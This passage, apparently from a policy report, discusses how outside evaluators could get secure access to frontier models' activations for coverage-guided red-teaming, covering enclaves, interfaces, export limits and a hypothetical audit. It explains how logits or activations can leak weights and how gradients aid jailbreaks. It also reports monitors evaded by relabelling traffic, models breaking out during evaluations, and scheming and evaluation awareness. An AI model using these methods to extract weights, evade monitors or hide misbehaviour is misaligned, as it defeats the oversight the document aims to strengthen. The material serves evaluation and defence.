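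Evaluators have also written their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. A common format would help readers see, for instance, that one evaluator chose its own tests while another could use only those the developer approved. But the standard has no legal force, and a developer that rejects its conditions can decline to work with the evaluator.

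| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can get access to the model | Could it provide activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission and experts it appoints | Probably, on the Commission's request |
| Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Developers that sign it | The developer's evaluation teams and the external evaluators it engages | Yes, where appropriate to the risk and method |
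| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nobody by right | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Nobody by right | No |
| AEF-1 | Nobody, unless the parties adopt it | Evaluators whose agreements provide for it | Only if the developer agrees |

An external tester who wants access to activations must therefore, realistically, either be appointed by the Commission or persuade a developer to grant it, perhaps by arguing that the Code of Practice makes such access appropriate. Both routes depend on someone else deciding which questions are worth asking.

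### When access becomes evidence

Soon after the September pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to make sure outside evaluators' access produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence applies to activations too. A tester could record every neuron in a model for six weeks and still have no evidence about its safety, because the recordings are evidence only when they bear on a specific claim that could turn out to be false.

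Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with burglary even when they are framed as fiction. A harmful reply to such a request would refute the claim, and anyone with the prompt could check the reply. If a search found no such reply, high coverage of the features for theft and fiction would support the claim a little, by showing that the search had tried relevant prompts. Coverage alone would not support the claim, because a model can give a harmful reply to every prompt that raises coverage.

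*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, similarly warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. Testers could then justify a request for internals by identifying a claim they cannot check without them.

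A drawback of this approach is that a developer that writes the claims can leave out the questions it finds hardest to answer. Coverage-guided search is most useful for finding failures that nobody has thought of, and these may not correspond to any existing claim. Evaluators would therefore also need some time and access for open-ended searches. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run is a good model.

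EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' skill and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Work on internals is particularly hard to repeat. Another team can easily resend a prompt to a released model, but to repeat a coverage measurement it needs the same checkpoint, layers, dictionary and threshold. If the developer withdraws the checkpoint when the pilot ends, no outside team can repeat the measurement, however carefully the first team described it.

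Deep access can also leave experts unsure. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Feature labels and activation patterns are at least as open to interpretation, so evaluators would need time to test rival explanations and permission to publish enough detail for others to judge which fits best.

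## Opening internals without handing over the weights

Developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing internals. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer that offers testers activations instead of weights still has to work out what information the activations reveal and how to deliver them safely.

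### The developer's security case

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sorted the security risks of outside testing into seven categories and rated how much each kind of access adds to them. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant the access, funded the project.

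The table gives their ratings for three kinds of access. "High" means the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The last row is a possible outcome of the seven risks and is rated separately from them.

| Risk | What happens | Prompts and replies | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
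| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy or trains an imitation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
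| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings in the column for reading internals probably overstate the risk of a coverage search, because the matrix puts activations and weights in the same row. It rates model theft "high" because someone could copy the weights and steal the model's architecture, and accidental exposure "high" because architectural details could leak and weight files could be left in badly configured storage. A tester who receives activations from one layer has no weight file that could be stolen or leaked. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative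 and expect others to revise them. Splitting this row into activations and weights would be a useful revision.

The RUSI version of Charnock and colleagues' access levels also allows more at AL2, the middle level. It includes "partial access of selected activations", which Charnock and colleagues list only under AL3. If developers adopted the RUSI version, a tester could ask for AL2 and still run a coverage search.

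### What exposed numbers give away

Researchers showed in 2024 that outsiders can learn about a closed model's construction from its outputs alone. A transformer's last step multiplies the final activation vector *h* by a table of weights *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits *z*:

*z* = *Wh*

If *h* has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 logits is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. Someone with enough of these lists can work out the number of columns, which is the length of *h*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes this attack and a second one that recovers *W* from the logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used a related method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had activation vectors of about 4,096 numbers.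 They estimated that learning such details about that model would cost under $1,000.

A tester with raw activations can read the length of *h* from a single vector, without an attack. The greater danger is that a tester who has both *h* and *z* for enough different tokens can use ordinary algebra to solve for *W*, the only unknown left. A few long prompts would supply enough tokens, so limiting the number of prompts would hardly help. The same method works for any matrix that the model multiplies by one recorded vector to produce another. Recording the residual stream at one layer in the middle of the model is much safer, because many nonlinear steps separate it from both the prompt and the reply.

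Gradients can expose weights even more directly. For a single logit *y* = *w* · *h*, the gradient of *y* with respect to *h* is *w*, a row of the weight table. Gradients with respect to the prompt pass through the whole model and mix many weights together, so individual weights are harder to recover from them. They are also the most useful kind for writing jailbreaks, as shown by the large drop in *NeuronFuzz*'s success rate without gradients. Sharing gradients therefore raises the risks of both theft and safety bypass, but the RUSI matrix does not list gradients.

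Fine-tuning reveals little about the existing weights, but unlike a coverage search, it can remove safeguards or add a backdoor. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate changes to internals as the riskiest form of access overall. A developer can limit the damage by letting testers fine-tune only an isolated copy and deleting it afterwards.

### An interface on the developer's servers

The simplest arrangement is an interface through which the tester sends a prompt and the developer's server returns the reply with some internal values attached. The UK AI Security Institute has published software that does most of this. Its vLLM-Lens is an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens* explains how a request passes through it. For the burglary prompt, the steps would be:

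1. The tester sends the prompt with an extra setting that asks for the activations at, say, layer 20.
2. The add-on reads the setting and attaches a hook to the model, which is a small piece of code that copies a layer's activations as the layer runs.
3. The server processes the prompt in a batch with other people's requests. The add-on looks up where each request starts and ends so that it copies only this tester's activations.
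4. It moves the copy out of the GPU's memory and compresses it without losing any detail.
5. When the reply is complete, the add-on attaches the activations and sends both to the tester.

The software also works on very large models. Its announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports a run on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. The run applied three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. On a model with 30 billion parameters, recording one layer for every token made vLLM about 20% slower.

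vLLM-Lens is a research tool and was not designed to withhold information from its user. It returns raw activations, and the settings used to request them can also be used to steer the model. A developer would have to block steering, restrict which layers a tester can request and add a step that reduces the activations before they leave the server. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a similar add-on, can already return a layer's activations whole or reduce them to their mean or their norm (the length of the vector). Neither reduction suits a coverage search, because the norm discards the direction, which the encoder needs, and averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful phrase. A developer could instead put an encoder and a threshold at the same point in the process.

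vLLM-Lens records only the residual stream. This is enough for a dictionary trained on the residual stream but not for neuron coverage, which would need extra hooks. Cooney's documentation says that AI coding agents should be able to add these fairly easily.

An interface protects the developer better than the tester. The developer can see every prompt, and could train the next model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' secrets need protection as well as the developer's. Some security measures make that harder. Hurel and colleagues, for example, recommend that developers review the pattern of a tester's queries to prevent capability reconstruction, but this review could reveal the tester's method. The tester also cannot independently confirm which model produced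 the numbers it receives.

### Working on site

A tester can instead go to the developer's offices and study the activations there. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this arrangement for evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing, but acknowledge that it is hard to organise.

In one possible arrangement, a tester works at a company workstation that blocks exports. The tester writes a short script that sends the burglary prompt to the model, and the company's recording tool saves the activations from layer 20 to the company's disk. The tester runs the encoder, finds the legal risk feature just below the threshold, and tries a lower threshold. An engineer at the next desk says the dictionary works better at layer 24, so the tester repeats the request there. At the end of the day, the tester asks to take away a coverage figure,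 a list of features that no prompt activated, and the prompts that produced harmful replies. A staff member checks the file and releases it.

Embedding testers at the developer gives them the most freedom. They can look at raw activations, change the plan halfway through and ask questions of the people who built the tools, while the developer exports only a small file. The METR researchers at Anthropic work roughly this way, although it is unclear whether they can record activations.

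The tester also depends on the developer more than in any other arrangement. The developer supplies the computer, the recording tool and the model, can see the prompts, and decides what the tester can take away. A dishonest developer could load a safer version of the model for the visit. Testers also create security risks, because someone with a company laptop can lose a password or keep an account after the project ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for ending access. These measures are standard in other industries and cost little compared with building new infrastructure.

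### A clean room that both sides can check

In the third arrangement, the developer can load the weights and the tester can load the prompts into a trusted execution environment, or enclave, so neither side has to show them to the other. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only for computation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that it is designed to protect the data even if an attacker controls the computer's operating system.

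Both sides need evidence of what the enclave will do with their data, which attestation provides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the manufacturer's certificates confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The tester then compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed to use. If the software's source code is public and always produces an identical program, anyone can rebuild it and check that the hashes match.

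Nobody has publicly reported sending an activation request to a closed frontier model in this way, but the steps that Trask and colleagues describe could be adapted for one:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that runs the model, records layer 20, applies the encoder and releases one bit per feature.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and both check its signed hashes. Whoever starts it can turn it off but has no other special powers.
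3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the tester uploads the encrypted burglary prompt.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the prompt, copies the activations and turns them into bits.
6. The enclave sends the bits and the model's reply to the tester and shuts down, which destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

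The code that records activations has to be part of the agreed program from the start. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that an enclave disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so nobody can attach a recording tool from outside. If the tester later wants to record a different layer, the program may need a new hash and another approval, unless the original version let the tester choose the layer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such projects more than the hardware does.

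A fixed program is also poorly suited to open-ended exploration, because a tester who wants to browse the activations and follow up anything strange cannot easily write the instructions in advance. *Auditor in a box* discusses putting a trusted language model inside the enclave as the intermediary, which could handle less formal instructions. The tester and developer would then both have to trust that model's judgement, including its ability to resist manipulation by the other side.

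### The first tests with a closed model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small one by the standards of late 2026. AVERI tested it on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, using unpublished prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in a local context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Google could not see the replies either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined,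 the non-profit that wrote PySyft.

This improved on a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's institute and OpenMined. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial, which used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own. The test data was five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side had anything to protect.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 pilot still required the evaluators to trust Google in several ways. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude,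 but this enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would make the evidence stronger.

Enclaves have weaknesses of their own. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has known vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds a significant layer of defence. This is a good reason to use an enclave alongside contracts, vetting and limits on what leaves it.

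Attestation alone also cannot show that the weights in the enclave are the ones the public uses. A hash proves that two sessions used the same file, but a developer could supply a specially prepared file for both. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave publish its signed results to a public registry, so that users can check whether their system is the one that was audited. The prototype ran benchmarks in enclaves on Amazon's cloud and got the expected results. For this to work with a chatbot, the developer would also have to run the public version in attested hardware.

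### The ICML proposal

The Google pilot returned only the model's replies. A proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, describes how a clean room could also provide internals. It has three main parts:

- **Confidential computing** protects the weights and the evaluator's material inside attested hardware.
- **An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface** gives evaluators a standard set of measurements from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters.
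- **A governed egress pipeline** checks and limits everything that leaves, to put a bound on how much an evaluator could extract.

For the burglary prompt, the tester would ask the interface for the features active at a particular layer. The interface would compute them inside the enclave, and the egress pipeline would check the result against the agreed limits before releasing it. The proposal includes three setups that distribute trust differently, so that a developer who rejects one might accept another.

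The pipeline reduces the risk of extraction but does not remove it. A tester could stay within the limits on every request and still learn a great deal from thousands of them. Whoever sets the limits also has to anticipate which combinations of measurements are dangerous, such as final activations together with logits. Each kind of measurement the interface offers adds code that could contain a security flaw.

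According to the proposal, the confidential computing is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer is a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested. The proposal recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope. More broadly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

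Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has partly closed this gap. The main public account of its experiment is *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a blog post by Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used. According to the post, Pour Demain's technical brief shows vLLM-Lens working inside enclaves, along with a layer that controls access and monitors exports. Pour Demain's wider design would also let auditors steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the prompt and see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses.

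Pour Demain ran its experiment on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, so there were no secret weights to protect. Google's pilot protected a closed model but gave evaluators no activations. The next useful test would give evaluators activations from a closed model while keeping its weights secret, and most of the components now exist.

### What recording costs inside an enclave

Pour Demain found that confidential computing made GLM-5.1 about a third slower when vLLM-Lens was recording its activations. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma give the overhead as 33% to 38% and break it down by source. The times in the table appear to come from another model, which they do not name. The last column gives their GLM-5.1 figures where available.

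| Set-up | Without confidential computing | With it | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the increase comes from eager mode, not from copying the activations. A GPU carries out hundreds of operations to generate one token, and the computer's main processor normally has to start each one. vLLM avoids most of this work by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it with a single instruction for each later token. A replay does not run the hooks that vLLM-Lens uses to copy activations, so vLLM-Lens has to turn replay off and start every operation separately, which is called eager mode. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between the main processor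 and the GPU, which adds a small delay to every exchange, and eager mode requires far more exchanges.

The 33% to 38% figure compares recording inside an enclave with recording outside one, so it leaves out the slowdown from eager mode. In the table, recording inside an enclave is almost five times slower than running ordinary vLLM outside one (2.168 seconds versus 0.445). If these are the times for single requests, sending 10,000 prompts one after another would take about six hours instead of about an hour and a quarter. That is acceptable for a safety test, but the extra computing would be expensive for a service with millions of users. The slowdown is also much larger than the 20% in the vLLM-Lens announcement, probably because that test processed many prompts at once, which spreads the time spent starting each operation across them.

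Better software could remove much of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using eager mode only for the layers with hooks and replaying the rest. This would especially suit dictionary coverage, which needs only one layer. A tester who measures coverage on the prompt alone could also request a single token from the recording server and get the full reply from an ordinary server. This should avoid most of the slow exchanges, because the model processes a prompt in far fewer steps than it needs to generate a long reply.

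Tinfoil has a commercial interest in these results, and Pour Demain worked with the company. But vLLM-Lens is free, so anyone with suitable hardware can easily test the explanation for the overhead by comparing the same three set-ups.

### What a coverage search needs to take out

In any of these arrangements, the main thing a developer can control is which data leave the server. For a search of 10,000 prompts, the options range from 164 gigabytes of raw activations to 1.25 kilobytes of yes-or-no answers. The table compares what each option could reveal.

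| What the server returns | What one answer reveals | What many answers could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations at one layer | The length of the activation vector and everything represented at that layer | Enough data to train a dictionary or a better imitation, and possibly weights if the tester also has logits or other layers |
| Active features and their strengths | Which concepts the dictionary finds at each word | Approximate activations, if the tester also has the decoder |
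| One bit per feature | Which concepts appear anywhere in the prompt | Which words activate a feature |
| Number of new features | How much the prompt adds | How similarly the model represents any two prompts |
| Keep or discard | Whether the prompt adds anything | Which prompts add nothing to others |

Raw activations are hard to justify for a routine search because they carry a risk of extraction and require the developer to allow very large exports. GLM-5.1's weights would be about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If the egress pipeline allowed 164 gigabytes out, an attacker who took over the tester's program could use that allowance to export more than a fifth of the weights. With one bit per feature, the allowance would be 82 megabytes, about 1/9,000 of the size of the weights.

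If a developer gives testers the full dictionary along with a list of features, they can use the decoder and the feature strengths to rebuild a close approximation of the raw activations. A developer who wants to protect the activations should therefore keep the decoder and give testers only the feature labels. Testers could then no longer calculate the reconstruction error, but the server could send it as one extra number per prompt.

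Reporting only one bit per feature hides where in the prompt a feature was active, but a tester can find the location by repeatedly halving the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 64 words and a single word activates the theft feature. The tester sends half the prompt, sees whether the feature is still active, and then halves whichever part contains the word. Six requests are enough to identify it. With more requests, the tester could look for a way of asking about burglary that doesn't activate the feature. This would be useful to a criminal, but it is also what a red-teamer should look for. No filter on the output can distinguish a criminal from a red-teamer, so the developer has to rely on vetting testers and on agreements about how they disclose what they find.

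Even a count of newly activated features can reveal which prompts the model treats as similar. Suppose prompt A activates 300 features and prompt B activates 250 when each is the first prompt in a new session. If the tester sends B after A and the server reports 40 new features, the two prompts share 210. By repeating this for many pairs, the tester could map the similarities between prompts. That map might help someone train an imitation of the model, though much less than the raw activations would. The developer can make this harder by limiting when testers can reset the record of covered features.

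A tester can learn at most one bit from each keep-or-discard answer, so 10,000 answers reveal at most 10,000 bits. The weights of GLM-5.1, at one byte per parameter, contain about 6 trillion bits. The tester also receives the model's replies. If each reply has 500 tokens and each token takes two bytes, 10,000 replies come to 10 megabytes, or 8,000 times as much data as the keep-or-discard answers. A developer who already lets a tester read thousands of replies therefore takes on very little extra risk of theft by adding one bit to each.

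Adding random errors to the answers would make them even less precise. Tlaie and Farrell, as well as Hurel and colleagues, include differential privacy, a formal method for adding noise, among the possible protections. A coverage search can tolerate some mistakes, since a wrong answer only wastes a prompt or loses a useful one. But if the server adds fresh noise each time, a tester can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the noise away. To prevent this, the server would have to store its answer to each prompt and repeat it.

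The less the server returns, the more the tester has to take on trust. A tester with raw activations can rerun the encoder and check the result, but a single bit looks the same whether the server computed it correctly, used the wrong threshold or made it up. Attestation is therefore most valuable for the smallest outputs, because it shows that the agreed program produced them. The enclave could also keep the raw activations in encrypted storage until the project ends, so the tester can try a different threshold later without exporting anything more.

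The clean room could run an automated search without returning intermediate answers. The program that alters prompts, records features and decides what to keep can run entirely inside the enclave, with a classifier checking the replies. At the end, the tester would receive the harmful prompts and replies, the final coverage figure and the list of features that no prompt activated. The developer would reveal less than through an interface that answers 10,000 separate requests, and would not see the tester's prompts. A person who wants to plan the next search from the results would still need one bit per feature, or to work on site.

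## What external testers could check with such access

A tester who can record activations through one of these arrangements can check a developer's coverage figure instead of trusting it. No outside team has publicly reported auditing such a figure for a closed frontier model, so the audit below is hypothetical and all its numbers are invented.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer claims that its 20,000 red-team prompts cover its model broadly because they activate 62% of the features in its dictionary (620,000 of 1,000,000). "Broadly" is too vague to test, so for a claim-based assessment of the kind Apollo Research proposed, the developer and the testers would first need to agree on a more precise claim. They settle on two statements, that the prompts activate at least 60% of the features and that they cover every serious kind of harm.

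The tester first replays the developer's prompts. The server runs them through the same checkpoint and returns one bit per feature, or 125 kilobytes per prompt. The tester then counts the features that at least one prompt activated. A count of 620,000 confirms the first statement for this dictionary, layer and threshold. A count of 540,000 would refute it, and the tester would compare its list of features with the developer's to find out why. If the 80,000 missing features were only weakly active in the developer's records, the tester and developer probably used different thresholds. If only a few hundred prompts activated all of the missing features in those records, the developer may have left those prompts out of the set it handed over.

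Next, the tester sends 5,000 secret prompts of its own. They activate 410,000 features, but the developer's prompts had already activated 380,000 of these. The other 30,000 are new, so the combined coverage is:

(620,000 + 30,000) / 1,000,000 = 65%

Coverage rose from 62% to 65%, but this is not yet evidence about failures, because the formula counts features, not replies. Coverage would be 65% whether the model safely refused all 5,000 prompts or gave a harmful reply to every one. The tester also has to judge the replies, then compare the prompts that activated new features with those that did not. The table shows two possible outcomes.

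| Secret prompts | Number | Harmful replies, outcome A | Harmful replies, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated at least one new feature | 1,200 | 12 (1%) | 36 (3%) |
| Activated nothing new | 3,800 | 38 (1%) | 38 (1%) |

In outcome A, prompts that added coverage caused failures no more often than other prompts, so coverage was a poor guide to finding failures. In outcome B, these prompts caused failures three times as often as the others. The tester would then have reason to search further among the uncovered features, after ruling out simpler explanations, such as these prompts being longer or more persistent.

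The 30,000 new features may not represent new subjects either, since a rare feature can switch on or off when someone rewords a prompt. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures this with a "retention gap", which is the share of active rare features that stay active in a paraphrase minus the share that are active in a paraphrase of unrelated text. If the shares were 70% and 10%, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A small gap would mean coverage depends heavily on wording. The tester can check this by rewording 5,000 of the developer's own prompts. If that alone activates 25,000 new features, the 30,000 from the secret prompts are much weaker evidence of new subjects.

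### Inspecting what nobody activated

Neither set of prompts activated the remaining 350,000 features. Some of these are probably dead features, which never activate on normal text. Suppose the developer runs a billion tokens of varied text through the model and 200,000 of them stay inactive. Excluding those, the dictionary has 800,000 features, and the same prompts cover 81% of it instead of 65%. The tester should report both figures.

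That leaves 150,000 features that ordinary text can activate but the red-team prompts did not. The tester reads the labels of a random 1,000 and judges 20 of them relevant to safety, which suggests that about 3,000 of the 150,000 are relevant (95% confidence interval roughly 2,000 to 4,600). Several of the 20 concern crimes described in fiction, so the tester writes 200 prompts that ask for help with a burglary as part of a story. Six get harmful replies, which refute the developer's second statement. Anyone who can query the model can check these replies without access to its internals.

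The labels may be wrong, so the tester should also test some features directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature with 45 stored examples, most of which suggested that it responded to the English word "the". When the researchers tried every token in the model's vocabulary, the feature responded to "in the" and to Italian equivalents such as "nel" and "nella". None of the 22 tokens that activated it appeared in the stored examples. This feature is harmless under either description, but the same kind of error could make a dangerous feature look irrelevant. Such a scan requires only read access to activations, but a very large number of short queries.

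### A precedent from monitoring

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which an outsider checked a different kind of coverage inside a developer. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing one setting removed the label. They also missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

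A small gap in coverage can matter a lot. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors missed the incident in which its models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, because they did not run on those cybersecurity evaluations. Similarly, a dictionary could cover most of a model's features and omit the most dangerous ones.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, treat coverage and capability as separate claims. The coverage claim is that monitors run wherever a developer uses AI internally, and the capability claim is that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. Red-teaming needs the same distinction, since a prompt can activate a feature without being difficult enough to expose a failure.

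Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. One is that strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest the model has no propensity to subvert its developer. Evaluators could also use dictionary coverage to help judge whether the red-teaming was strong, along with the skill and effort that went into the prompts.

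### Further uses

With the same access, or a little more, external testers could run several other checks. Most parts of these checks have been tried, but rarely by outsiders using a closed model's internals.

| Use | Access needed | Demonstrated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing coverage | Activations, a dictionary and the developer's prompts | On open models | By outsiders on a closed model |
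| Comparing two checkpoints | Activations from both, and a dictionary that fits both | By outsiders from replies alone, and by a developer using features | By outsiders using features |
| Comparing developers | The same prompts and scoring rules at each developer | With a shared questionnaire about safety practices | With coverage figures |
| Training an independent dictionary | Activations for hundreds of millions of tokens, or permission to run training code on site | On open models | By outsiders on a closed frontier model |
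| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Changing activations, or editing the model's reasoning | By a developer through activations, and jointly with outsiders by editing reasoning | By outsiders through a closed model's activations |

**Comparing two checkpoints.** With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed about half as often when the prompt gave it no particular goal, with no significant change when the prompt strongly pushed a goal. Apollo compared only the models' behaviour. With access to activations, testers could also see which features had become more or less active, as Anthropic has done with its own checkpoints.

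Total coverage is a poor way to compare checkpoints. Suppose the developer's prompts activate 620,000 features in the first checkpoint and 610,000 in the second. The drop of 10,000 could mean that 25,000 features stopped responding and 15,000 others started, so the tester needs a list of each group. The tester also has to check that the dictionary still fits the second checkpoint.

Checkpoints from the middle of training may be the most useful. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. They warn that some behaviour may become invisible by the end of training, for example if the model learns to describe it innocuously. Apollo Research has proposed that third parties routinely examine intermediate checkpoints along with the training data and reward signals. Developers can provide access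 to checkpoints relatively easily, through the same kind of interface as a released model, while training continues.

**Comparing developers.** Suppose a second developer reports that its prompts cover 80,000 of the 100,000 features in its dictionary. Its 80% coverage may not be better than the first developer's 62%, because its smaller dictionary may have one broad feature where the larger one has several narrow ones.

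A fairer comparison would send the same secret prompts to both models and judge the replies by the same rules, which requires no access to internals. Outsiders can also compare practices by giving developers the same questionnaire, as METR did with a detailed one for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. Comparing coverage would require a dictionary shared between the models, like those researchers have built for small open models. Two competing developers would have to supply activations for it, which seems unlikely without a trusted third party.

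A tester could train an independent dictionary to look for concepts that the developer's dictionary lacks. The tester would run the developer's prompts through both dictionaries, then look in its own for relevant features that none of the prompts activated, and investigate each one.

The main obstacle is again the amount of data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 800 million tokens to train dictionaries for three small models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary with a million features would probably need more, so the tester would probably have to train it on the developer's servers.

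**Suppressing evaluation awareness.** A tester who can change activations could repeat the 5,000 secret prompts while suppressing the model's recognition of tests. The tester should also repeat them with a random change of the same size, because any disturbance might weaken the model's refusals. If the normal run produced 50 harmful replies, the random change 55 and the suppression 90, most of the increase would be specific to the suppressed direction. The increase might still come from damage to a safeguard, as Anthropic cautioned about its own experiments, so the tester should look for an ordinary prompt that causes the same failures. Features active in the altered runs should not count towards coverage, since the tester's changes may have activated them.

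### Internal evidence can make a report worse

Evidence from inside a model can make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested how such evidence affected an AI auditor. The auditor, a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B), wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. In some conditions it received a package of evidence about how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage. The package included feature labels, logit lens results and the effects of steering. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. In the last column, a lower score is better.

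| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less grounded and less useful. Combining it with sentences from the passage made them slightly more useful than the sentences alone, though the combined evidence was also much larger. Most worryingly, the auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. Of the 60 reports based on the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who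 checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have missed the misuse.

Yoo did not test human auditors, and the right answer was always in the passage, unlike in a search for unknown failures. The test is still easy to adapt to a coverage audit. A colleague could give the tester two lists of feature labels, one for uncovered features and one for covered features, without saying which is which. If the tester finds equally convincing "gaps" in both, the labels do not really support the conclusion.

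### What a report should disclose

Readers cannot rely on a coverage figure without knowing how the tester obtained it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, lists six kinds of context that an audit report should give. The second column applies them to a coverage audit.

| Context | What a coverage report should state |
|---|---|
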